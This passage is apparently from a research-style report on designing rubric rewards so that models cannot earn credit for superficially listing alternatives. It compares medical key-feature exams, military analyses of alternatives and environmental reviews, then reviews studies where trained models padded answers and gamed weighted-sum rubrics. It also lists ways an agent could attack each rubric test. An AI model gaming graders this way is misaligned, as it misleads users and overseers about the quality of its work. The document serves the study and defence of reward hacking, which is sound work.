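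Regehr et al. compared checklist scores with experts' overall ratings in a surgical examination. The overall ratings were more consistent from station to station and more valid. Giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their ratings.

Checklists have performed better in later work. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that it did well because each item had a five-point scale, whereas most earlier checklists had only yes or no. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a general move from simple ticks to grouped items that can carry different weights.

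The problem therefore seems to lie more in the yes/no scoring than in the checklist itself, because a perfunctory question gets the same credit as a probing one. "Considers at least three alternatives" is scored the same way.

### Scoring only the decisions that matter

In the 1980s, Georges Bordage and Gordon Page argued that handling each case well depends on a few critical steps, which they called key features, and proposed a test that would score only those. Canada's national qualifying examination for doctors replaced patient management problems with this format in 1992.

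The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) include an example very close to an alternatives criterion. Candidates list possible diagnoses for a patient with a painful knee. Only septic arthritis, a joint infection, earns points, because it is the diagnosis that new doctors are most likely to miss. The other diagnoses may be sensible, but giving credit for them would reward candidates who wrote long lists and missed the infection.

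The format also limits the number of answers. One question describes a painful, swollen calf and allows two diagnoses. Deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot) earns the full point, but a candidate who lists three diagnoses gets zero, even if deep vein thrombosis is one of them.

Other questions let candidates select "as many as are appropriate" but have a limit that candidates can't see. In one, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant arrives with heavy bleeding, and the candidate chooses from 16 actions. Candidates can earn three points, one each for ordering an ultrasound scan, not sending her home, and not performing a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding. A candidate who selects more than six actions loses all three points. Candidates also lose a point for some dangerous choices, whatever else they select.

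Writers following the guidelines should also reject any question a candidate could answer without reading the case. Under the same rule, an agent would get no credit for generic options such as "do nothing and monitor the situation".

A key-feature examination depends on experts agreeing about which steps are critical. In a 1995 study that the guidelines cite, directors of student training from across Canada endorsed 92 percent of the committee's key features. They came up with 94 percent of the features themselves when given only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation. Experts had disagreed about the best path through a whole case, so they seem to agree more easily on the few most important steps than on a full procedure.

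Reliability, scored from 0 to 1, is how consistently the cases in a test rank the candidates. The evidence on it is respectable but uneven.

| Source | Reliability | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* | about 0.70 | 32 cases in 3.5 hours |
| RACGP's *Exam report 2025.2 KFP* (2025) | 0.71 | 1,160 Australian candidates |
| *An innovative method to assess clinical reasoning skills* | 0.49, 0.65 and 0.80 | three earlier studies |
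| *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* | 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 to 40 cases |

These numbers don't show that limiting answers works. The Canadian guidelines attribute the improvement over the older format to the number of cases, since short questions let a candidate attempt about 32 cases in the time 10 used to take. None of these sources compares the same questions with and without a limit. The guidelines also describe the format as the best predictor of later complaints against doctors, but this is the examining body's summary of the research on its own test.

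### Objections to key-feature examinations

Someone has to write the key for every case. In Canada, a committee defined the critical steps at one meeting and wrote the questions at another, and each problem needed a reference to the medical literature. Novice writers were reluctant to test only the critical steps. Candidates also get no credit for a good answer that the committee missed, and a reference list of serious rivals would have the same problem.

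Losing every mark for one extra answer is also a blunt penalty, because a candidate who names the clot and two other diagnoses scores the same as one who has no idea. Farmer and Page explain that the penalty exists to emphasise the instruction about how many answers to give. They report that examiners don't subtract marks for each wrong answer, because this doesn't improve reliability and may only separate cautious students from bold ones.

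*How we developed and piloted an electronic key features examination* describes a trial of the exam with 162 students at eight US medical schools. Most of those who answered a survey said it was harder than a multiple-choice test, and 83 percent agreed that it reflected problems seen in practice.

Canada has since dropped the format. The Medical Council of Canada's *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023) announced that multiple-choice questions would replace the 38 decision-making cases and test the same skills. It cited a shorter examination, a better experience for candidates and faster results. These reasons suggest that the format was a burden to run, but they don't include any fault in the scoring.

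Australia's college of general practitioners, the RACGP, kept its key-feature examination but stopped asking for written answers in July 2025. The Medical Republic's *Major college exam to be fully multi-choice* (2024) reports that the new version has 70 cases instead of about 25 and is faster to mark. The change may make the exam worse at identifying weak candidates. The Canadian guidelines found that written answers did this better than menus, which supply some of the options that candidates would otherwise have to think of.

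The Australian exam now deducts a fixed 0.35 percent of the overall score for each extra answer, according to *Five Key Takeaways from the RACGP 2025.1 Key Feature Problem Exam Report* (2025) by GPEx, a company that trains candidates. If the exam's 70 cases count equally, each is worth about 1.4 percent, and a correct answer in a case that asks for four is worth about 0.36 percent. So even if a candidate was certain that a fifth answer was right and could earn credit for it, adding it would gain them almost nothing.

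GPEx notes that wrong answers within the limit still lose no marks, so a candidate who knows two of the four answers should guess the other two.

Candidates apparently learned the habit in earlier examinations. In *7 mistakes made in the KFP fellowship examinations according to the RACGP*, the company GPEx reminds them that they used to write down everything they knew about a topic, "and it worked". This is a coach's anecdote, but it fits the college's reports. The August 2025 report still lists the number of answers as a recurring theme, years after the penalty became familiar.

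### Weapons programs with a favourite

Before a major US weapons program begins development, the military service behind it has to compare the effectiveness, cost and risks of several solutions. This "analysis of alternatives" can take a few months to several years and cost a few hundred thousand to several million dollars.

*Defense Acquisitions* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 32 programs started since fiscal year 2003. Ten had no formal analysis of alternatives. Another 13 compared two to five options of a single kind, such as helicopters. The other 9 compared at least eight options of one kind, or options of different kinds, such as ships and aircraft. The auditors then checked which programs had high growth, meaning a cost increase of 25 percent or more or a delay of over a year.

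| Type of analysis | Programs | With high growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Narrow range of options | 13 | 8 |
| Broad range of options | 9 | 1 |
| Little or no assessment of risks | 12 | 7 |
| Adequate assessment of risks | 10 | 2 |

The last two rows divide the same 22 analyses by how well they assessed risks. Eight of the nine broad analyses assessed risks adequately, compared with two of the 13 narrow ones. Because breadth and depth went together, the figures can't show whether the extra options or the more careful analysis helped.

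Some projects were also harder than others. Programs with no analysis of alternatives did better than those with a narrow one, and the auditors thought seven of the ten programs that skipped the analysis had good reason to, for example because they were planned upgrades of existing systems. GAO does not claim that narrow lists caused the overruns, and notes that many factors affect costs.

These results suit Garvin and Roberto's advice to track the number of options, but nobody was paying the services per option.

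Several officials told the auditors that the analyses had often simply validated a solution the service had already selected. For example, when the Army wanted to replace its ageing Kiowa helicopters with the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, its analysis compared improving the Kiowa with buying helicopters that needed no development. It left out unmanned aircraft, buying more of the existing attack helicopters or other reconnaissance equipment, and any mixture of these.

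After three years, estimated research and development costs had risen from about $360 million to $940 million. An Army-commissioned study gave several reasons, including questionable requirements, an aggressive schedule and a perceived preference for one helicopter model. The Defense Department cancelled the program in 2008 after concluding that at least one alternative could do the job at least as well for less money.

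The two options on the Army's list were different and worth considering, so a grader who checked each one would have found little wrong. In the terms used for scoring rules, the list had high precision and low recall. People who already favour one option can skew a list by what they leave out, even when every option on it is plausible.

The Navy's search for a new maritime patrol aircraft shows the value of considering a wider range of alternatives. Following guidance from Pentagon analysts, the Navy considered submarines, helicopters and unmanned aircraft before choosing a crewed aircraft. The comparison showed that unmanned aircraft could take over some of the patrols, and the Navy started a second program to build them. A strict grader might still have called the submarines filler. The crewed aircraft stayed on budget and on schedule, while the unmanned one had high cost or schedule growth.

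Sometimes the chosen option was missing from the comparison. *NGEN Alternatives* (Liang, 2011) reports GAO's finding that none of the alternatives assessed for a new Navy computer network matched the approach the Navy was taking. The cost estimates were also unreliable. A reader who counted the options, or even judged each one, could have missed both problems.

GAO later drew up 24 best practices for such analyses, which GAO's *Appendix XI* traces to its work on the Department of Energy. One test in GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* is whether the process was predisposed towards one alternative. The Defense Department has also tightened its rules. In its follow-up to the 2009 report, however, GAO noted that it had not assessed the guidance officials give for individual analyses, so it is unclear whether favourites are still chosen in advance.

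### Environmental reviews and the courts

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to consider alternatives when they prepare an environmental impact statement for a project. Opponents who think an agency considered too few can sue, something they could not do over an ordinary list of options.

Legal challenges to the alternatives an agency considered seldom succeed. *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* covers such challenges in the federal appeals courts from 1996 to 2005, and the agencies won 30 of 37. The most common complaint was that the agency had left out reasonable options. The second most common was that it had defined the project's purpose improperly. An agency that describes its goal narrowly enough can rule out every option but its own. Neither complaint is about listing hopeless options, so the threat of a lawsuit mainly encourages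 agencies to add options, as a reward for recall does.

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that opponents litigated only one in 450 decisions under the act over 13 years. That rate covers all kinds of decisions and complaints, so it is a poor estimate of the risk for a large and controversial project. For routine projects, the expected penalty for a weak comparison of alternatives is probably very small.

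Judges have also disagreed about how wide a range of alternatives agencies must consider. Kirsch and Rippy (1991) discuss *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., seemed to let agencies consider fewer alternatives than earlier cases had required. The same court later ruled against the US Fish and Wildlife Service over a project that threatened an endangered species, because the service had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives. *Union Neighbors United Inc. v. Jewell* (2020), a commentary on that case, suggests that courts may now expect an agency's alternatives to fit its stated goals, but that the ruling is unlikely to extend to projects with less serious effects.

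In 2023 Congress amended the act to require a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible, which excludes superficial options that are infeasible. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations that had explained how to choose alternatives. The same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies in cases under the act.

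Courts were still enforcing the duty to consider alternatives in February 2026. Environmental Law Reporter's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026) describes a challenge to an oil drilling project in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had approved the project after eliminating two alternatives, slower development and lower greenhouse gas emissions, without further analysis. A district court ruled that the Bureau had failed to rigorously evaluate a reasonable range of alternatives, and threw out the impact statement. The lawsuit dates from 2022, so the ruling is weak evidence of what courts will require of reviews that agencies write now.

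### How well the human record applies to agents

The most important difference between the Army's case and a model's is how much work it takes to add an option. The Army would have had to spend time and money analysing unmanned aircraft, so its list was too short. A model can add an option with almost no effort, so a list it writes to earn credit is more likely to be too long. The medical examinations are the closer analogy, since a candidate can also write down another diagnosis in seconds.

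An agent may decide to undo the release and only then write the alternatives section, just as a service may choose a helicopter and then commission the analysis. The finished list looks much the same as one written before the decision.

People also have rivals who will point out the alternatives they left out. When the Army skipped its analysis for an unmanned aircraft called Sky Warrior, the Air Force and the Joint Staff objected that it might duplicate the existing Predator. The Army went ahead anyway, and the aircraft's total cost rose by 138 percent, but someone with the knowledge and motive to object had named the missing alternative. Environmental groups also named a missing alternative in Wyoming. In training, no one argues for the backup payment provider unless the developer builds that role into the grading. The agent also has no career or reputation to lose when an engineer finds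 that the alternatives it listed were superficial.

Finally, candidates take an examination only a few times and are not allowed to disclose the questions, so a hidden limit of six answers can catch people who select everything. A model scored on thousands of answers would probably learn to stop at six without being told about the limit, and would then give six answers even when the case had fewer good ones.

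## Experiments that change how rubric points are added up

Canada's medical examiners discouraged padding by changing how they converted answers into marks, and developers can do the same when they train a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of medical criteria and changed only how the points were added up. It tested items that an answer names without analysing, which are close to superficial options, but it did not test an alternatives criterion.

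### What the reward pays for before training

The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

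Naming only the general topic earned no credit either. By analogy, an answer would earn credit for "add capacity" but not for "other fixes are possible." How much credit a name earns also depends on what the criteria require. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. An alternatives criterion that requires specific reasoning should be similarly hard to satisfy by only naming an alternative.

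### Higher coverage and worse advice

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum in three separate runs and tracked two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, the kind rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were never used in training, which assess whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50.

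When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. A repair plan that lists "undo the release" below eight other options has the same fault.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria and agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). When it compared medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's in 66 percent of the pairs with a clear winner, and a second grader, GPT-5.6-luna, did so in 94 percent. In writing tasks, both graders almost always preferred the trained model, so adding up points does not make every kind of answer worse.

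### Paying only for complete groups

Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ the criterion's weight. Under a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward $E[R]$ at the rate $w_i/\sum_i w_i$, however badly the answer does on everything else. A model therefore gains most by working on whichever criteria are easiest to meet. Criteria with equal weights may still affect the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader's scores can separate good from bad answers more widely on one criterion than on another. Whether an answer names alternatives is easier to judge than whether it analyzes them, so naming could easily have the wider gap.

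The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

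If the criteria in a group $G$ hold independently, the chance that the group earns its weight is the product of their separate chances. Differentiating the expected reward gives the new price of criterion $i$:

$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_G}{W} \prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_G$ is the group's weight and $W$ is the total weight. The product is the chance that the rest of the group holds. A criterion earns almost nothing while the answer is likely to fail the others, and it earns the whole group's weight when it is the only one missing.

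Suppose an answer earns three points only if it names a serious rival, analyses it and says what would favour it. The agent does the first 90 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent. If each criterion earned one point separately, improving any of them by ten percentage points would add 0.1 points to the average score. With grouping, and treating the three as independent, the same improvement adds 0.018 points for naming, 0.054 for analysing and 0.081 for saying what would favour the rival. They aren't fully independent, since an agent can't analyse an option without naming it, but a bare name earns nothing under grouping whether they are or not.

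In the payments failure, a rubric could have one such group for each of the three serious rivals. If the points are summed, Answer A earns up to 6 of the 9 points and Answer B earns 3 just for naming the rivals. Under grouping, Answer B earns nothing, but Answer A also risks losing more. If a strict grader decides that Answer A never says what would favour switching off the feature, it loses one point under a sum and three under grouping. The grader must also check that a single option meets all three criteria in a group, or an answer could name one rival, analyse another and still earn the points.

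Grouping can also leave a model with too little to learn from. The agent in this example completes the group in about 5 percent of its answers. If it writes eight answers to a question, there is a 64 percent chance that none completes the group. All eight then get the same reward from the group, so training cannot use it to favor one answer over another. When the researchers put all of a question's criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which adding a reward for meeting the entire rubric removed the gain from training on separate criteria.

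### Which change made the difference

The researchers varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
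| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same wording, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Full method, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Full method without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Grouping the same wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. New weights that tripled the value of critical criteria and removed credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help.

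One holistic score for the whole checklist, with no grouping, did as well as the full method, and so did partial credit for each group. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. A developer who worries that all-or-nothing groups would give a model too little to learn from could therefore use partial credit. The holistic result counts against Wang and Huang's argument that judging a whole answer at once doesn't solve the grader's problem.

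Halving the response limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly improved them, while the grouped answers were about 50 percent longer and clearly better. Length was therefore not the main cause of the decline. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at 3,000 characters.

The result held for dialogue but only partly for science. On the science rubrics, grouping the criteria without rewriting them or giving a holistic score recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while the full method, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The researchers suggest that combining many demanding criteria overloads the grader. An alternatives rubric that requires real analysis may resemble the science rubrics, so its developer should probably rewrite the criteria as well as group them.

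### Missing criteria or faulty addition

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to a lack of penalties. They acknowledge that their evidence was correlational, and they suggested adding negative criteria as a next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline it reports to adding up the rubric points, because changing only the aggregation improved the answers.

The same study also contains good evidence for the other side. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. Under a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding the criterion to the full method raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Compared with the original weighted sum, the criterion alone added 8.2 points and the full method alone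 added 10.8. Together they added 17.1, close to the sum of 19.0, so they seem to fix mostly different problems.

The added criterion has an advantage in this test because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers do not count it as part of their method. It also makes up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups.

The criterion also produces many false alarms. The training grader failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted. The failure rate rose to 81.7 percent when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1 percent when they deleted the key sentence instead, about the same as for paraphrases. The criterion therefore detects added material much better than missing substance.

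Grouping also depends on the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders often accepted answers that met only one part of a criterion, even though their instructions required every part. A group is one large criterion with many parts, so a weak grader could give full credit to an alternative that is only named. ProRubric relies on the grader to check that every part is met. It may be safer to have the grader give a separate verdict on each part and have a program check that all of them are met.

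### Where grouping stops helping

Even with the full method, the trained model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long. The reward still adds up points across groups, so a model can raise its score by adding material that completes another group. When judging without a rubric, the two graders disagreed about which model gave better answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in 67 percent of the decided medical pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 80 percent.

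A moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model helped considerably. With it, the full method reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, with answers of 4,900 characters. The same penalty left the weighted sum at 27.9. The model kept almost half of its gain in coverage, although the researchers present this kind of penalty mainly as something that stops learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples did better still. The researchers trained the model to imitate the answers with the highest rubric score out of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as with the full method. However, a larger 8B model lost 12 points on a difficult science test after the same training. A developer could similarly use an alternatives rubric to select examples, which would avoid giving a model hundreds of training steps in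 which to exploit it.

Grouping also has a drawback when a long list is the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the full method scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9, because grouping led the model to leave out niche cases.

Other researchers award some points only if an answer meets certain criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no points for the remaining criteria. If the correct diagnosis were essential, an agent couldn't make up for a wrong one by listing alternatives. But once every answer had the right diagnosis, adding superficial alternatives would still raise the score.

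*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a softer rule, which reduces credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails its prerequisite. For example, an answer that said what would favour an option would earn little credit for doing so unless it had analysed that option. This rule improved results by up to 15.5 percent over a plain sum and did better than a strict rule, but the rubric has to specify which criteria depend on which.

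### Dropping, revising and attacking the criteria

A developer can also keep summing the rubric points but make the criteria harder to exploit. The three methods below use different tests, so their gains can't be compared directly.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step and scored every answer to a given question on the same remaining criteria. They trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions. Dropping about half the criteria raised an 8B model's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peak medical score was almost the same with dropout (31.5) as without it (31.2), so the method mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results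 than dropping none.

The gain in medicine may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one setting, a 4B medical model. Dropping half the criteria gave 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gain in science is larger than that variation, but it also comes from single runs.

Dropout is unlikely to stop an agent from listing superficial options. The agent still earns credit for a bare name whenever the criterion is active, and the average incentive doesn't change, according to the researchers' derivation. Dropout only makes the reward for any single trick less reliable. It could make the problem worse if it drops "analyses each alternative" and keeps "names alternatives". A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria reward the same habit and dropout removes each one independently half the time, all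 three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50 percent.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric as the model changes. To test how much graders rely on the required content, Fan and Yoon first had a strong model delete that content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent.

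Their method therefore has the grader give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. The answer gets the lowest of the three as its credit for that criterion. Wordy or irrelevant answers can lose up to half of their reward. After each stage of training, a model proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. A change takes effect only if it brings grading closer to a reference panel's verdicts and preserves the original requirement.

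Fan and Yoon change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", because an answer could earn credit for the first version by remarking that guidelines vary by region. "Considers alternatives" has the same weakness and could be reworded in a similar way. Fan and Yoon also pair each question with a version that changes one important fact. In the payments example, that fact could be a sale that began just before the failures. Capacity would then become a leading explanation, and an agent that gave the same generic list in both cases should lose credit.

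Compared with standard training on a fixed rubric, the method raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hardest HealthBench questions. The final revised rubric was much less useful by itself. Retraining a 4B model on it recovered only 5.0 percent of the gain on HealthBench and 20.7 percent on a dental test. On both, the retrained model did worse than a model given standard training with the original rubric. A developer therefore can't count on reusing a revised rubric to train the next model. Each result comes from one run.

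*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly, and another confirms the fault. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style.

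Answer C is already an attack on "considers at least three alternatives", so this method should expose that criterion's weakness in the first round. However, an attack counts only if the answer earns full marks, so the method could miss a list that reliably earns half marks. It also splits criteria into single requirements with equal weights, so a repaired rubric might give separate points for naming an alternative and for analysing it, which grouping prevents. A developer could repair the criteria first and then group them, though none of these studies tested that combination.

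Of these methods, grouping has the best evidence of working against options that are named but not analyzed, because the researchers directly measured how much naming an item changed the reward. Grouping the criteria without rewording them reduced that change from +7.3 points to −0.3. MetaRubric's evidence check should also catch missing analysis if the criterion asks for it. None of the methods has been tested on a straw-man version of a serious alternative, which might satisfy the whole group of criteria.

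### What length penalties can and cannot do

Without a length penalty, answers can grow very long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing the penalty led to unstable growth that never levelled off, while the full method kept length steady. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which covers general tasks, answers grew rapidly without the penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

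A penalty can also remove useful work. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports that penalizing long reasoning lowered a model's benchmark score from 24.6 to 20.9, below its score before reinforcement learning. A penalty has little effect if its length threshold is too high. Every rubric run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* penalized answers above 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The trained model's average of 11,700 characters is probably about 3,000 tokens, so the penalty would not have applied to most answers.

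A length penalty could also lead the model to keep the names of rivals and delete the analysis, because names are much shorter. Suppose naming a rival earns one point and takes three words, while analysing it earns another point and takes fifty. A penalty of 0.03 points per word would subtract 0.09 points for the name and 1.5 for the analysis, so the model would score highest by giving only the name. The penalty may also miss padding, since the padded answers in the access-rules experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues became slightly shorter.

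*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrote search queries for a video service and learned to pad them within a length limit. It added clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant, which matched more of the videos that people had clicked. The system cut off overlong queries before scoring them, so the excess was not penalized. The researchers then added a gradual penalty that begins below the limit and a separate penalty for queries that reach it.

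Penalizing the number of items is more precise. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that identified emotions learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word was another chance to match the reference answer and synonyms were not penalized. The researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty based on how many words the model listed and how many the reference contained. The same rule would penalize Answer B for listing eight options when the case has three serious rivals. But like F1, it would not penalize an answer that only named three options without discussing them.

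## Rubrics that grade whether each option is relevant and seriously weighed

Whatever scoring formula a developer chooses, someone still has to decide what a listed option must contain to earn any credit. The example rubric below does this for the payments failure. Nobody has trained a model on it or measured how consistently graders apply it.

### A specimen rubric

The grader asks five questions about each alternative in an answer.

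| Test | Question for the grader | An option that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Could someone do it in the time available and with the powers at hand? | Rewrite the payments service tonight |
| Different | Would it lead to a different action from every other option, including the chosen one? | Reinstall last week's version |
| Not dominated | Does it beat every other available option in at least one respect that matters? | Close the whole shop until Monday |
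| Same considerations | Does the answer judge it by the considerations that decided the choice? | "Add capacity." |
| Winning condition | Does the answer name a checkable fact or priority that would make it the best choice? | "The backup provider could help in some situations." |

An option that is infeasible, redundant or dominated gets a mark of 0. Any other option earns half a mark if the answer judges it by the same considerations as the chosen one, and half a mark if the answer gives a winning condition. A program then combines the three highest marks, $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge m_3$:

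$$S = 3m_1 + 2m_2 + m_3.$$

The maximum score is 6. The case writer also names the strongest rival, and an answer that earns no mark for that rival can't score above 2.

The falling weights give the agent some reason to look for a third rival, which it wouldn't have under best-two scoring, but no reason to add a fourth. The cap is meant for lists like the Army's, which had two sensible helicopter options but left out better ones. An option that is only named still earns nothing, but half marks make the rule less strict than all-or-nothing groups of criteria, under which too few answers might score above zero for training to work.

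The Question–Option–Criteria framework, which *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) adapts for groups of AI agents, is a precedent for judging every option on the same considerations. It sets out a question, the possible answers and one weighted set of criteria for evaluating them. If the criteria could differ between options, an agent could reject the backup provider as too expensive and extra servers as too slow, without mentioning that its own choice is both slow and expensive.

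The winning condition is more useful if the agent writes it before looking at the evidence. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides, before each experiment, which results would support a hypothesis about its surroundings and which would count against it. An agent with access to the shop's systems could likewise write "add capacity if traffic has doubled" before checking the traffic.

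Now suppose the case writer names switching off the feature as the strongest rival. Answer A recommends undoing the release because that removes the cause the evidence points to, and it judges both alternatives on that basis. It says the backup provider would restore payments if the main provider were down, so that option earns 1. It never says when switching off the feature would be the best choice, so that option earns 0.5. The score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

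Answers B and C both score 0. B lists three serious, relevant alternatives without discussing any of them, and all of C's options are hopeless.

Answer A could reach 5 by adding that switching off the feature would be better if the feature itself caused the errors. It could reach 6 by also analysing capacity. An answer that analysed capacity and the backup provider perfectly but ignored the option of switching off the feature would drop from 5 to 2.

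B could easily have scored 3 by writing "add capacity if traffic has risen sharply" and giving a similar condition for each of the other two rivals. That score seems fair, because each line would tell the engineer what to check. B's zero may still look harsh, since an experienced engineer could get something out of "add capacity" alone.

### How an agent could attack each test

An agent can pass the feasibility test with options that sound practical but aren't available, such as moving payments to a second data centre that the shop doesn't have. The grader can catch this only if the case lists the shop's systems and what its engineers are authorised to do.

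An agent can make one option look like several, for example by listing three options that move a quarter, half or all of the traffic to the backup provider. A grader can stop this from raising the score by first grouping options that would lead to the same action, then marking only one per group. Groups that are too broad would combine switching off the feature with undoing the release, so the case writer should decide in advance whether such pairs count as separate options.

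A dominated option can escape detection if the agent comes up with an advantage for it, such as that closing the shop until Monday gives the staff a rest. The grader therefore needs a list of the considerations that matter. A straw version of an option is harder to catch, because the answer doesn't include the better version for comparison. The case writer should describe each serious rival at its best, so that the grader can compare that description with the agent's version.

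Requiring agents to weigh every option by the same considerations makes it easy for them to use a template. An agent could write "this is slower and riskier than undoing the release" after every option, whether or not it is true. Requiring a fact from the case, such as what the main provider's status page shows, makes the template harder to reuse.

An agent can also use a stock phrase as a winning condition, such as "if priorities changed" or "if the recommended fix failed", which would make almost any option win. The grader can check whether the condition would fit an unrelated case equally well and refuse credit if it would. Key-feature examinations exclude generic questions for the same reason. Other conditions are absurd. Closing the shop until Monday might be right if criminals controlled every payment, but nothing in the case makes that plausible.

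Finally, the agent can list more options, which gives an inconsistent grader more chances to credit a weak one by mistake. Grading only the first four options would limit this, and would also stop the agent from avoiding the cap by naming everything.

Most of these defences move work from the grader to the case writer, who must list the resources, relevant considerations and serious rivals for each decision. The case writer can also be wrong about the strongest rival. If the cap lowers the score of an answer that contains a well-argued option missing from the list, a developer could have a person review that answer.

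### Checklists for moral alternatives

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar checklist to moral dilemmas. The researchers started with 307 two-option dilemmas, about half from film plots and the rest describing conflicts an AI system might face. They then collected two more alternatives for each dilemma. A compromise keeps an important aim from each side through a concrete trade-off. A reframed alternative changes the conflict itself, for instance by bringing in someone left out of both options.

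People and 13 language models wrote both kinds of alternative for 164 of the dilemmas. Two evaluators graded a sample of 100 from the human writers and three of the models, answering yes (1), partly (0.5) or no (0) to each question on a checklist. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

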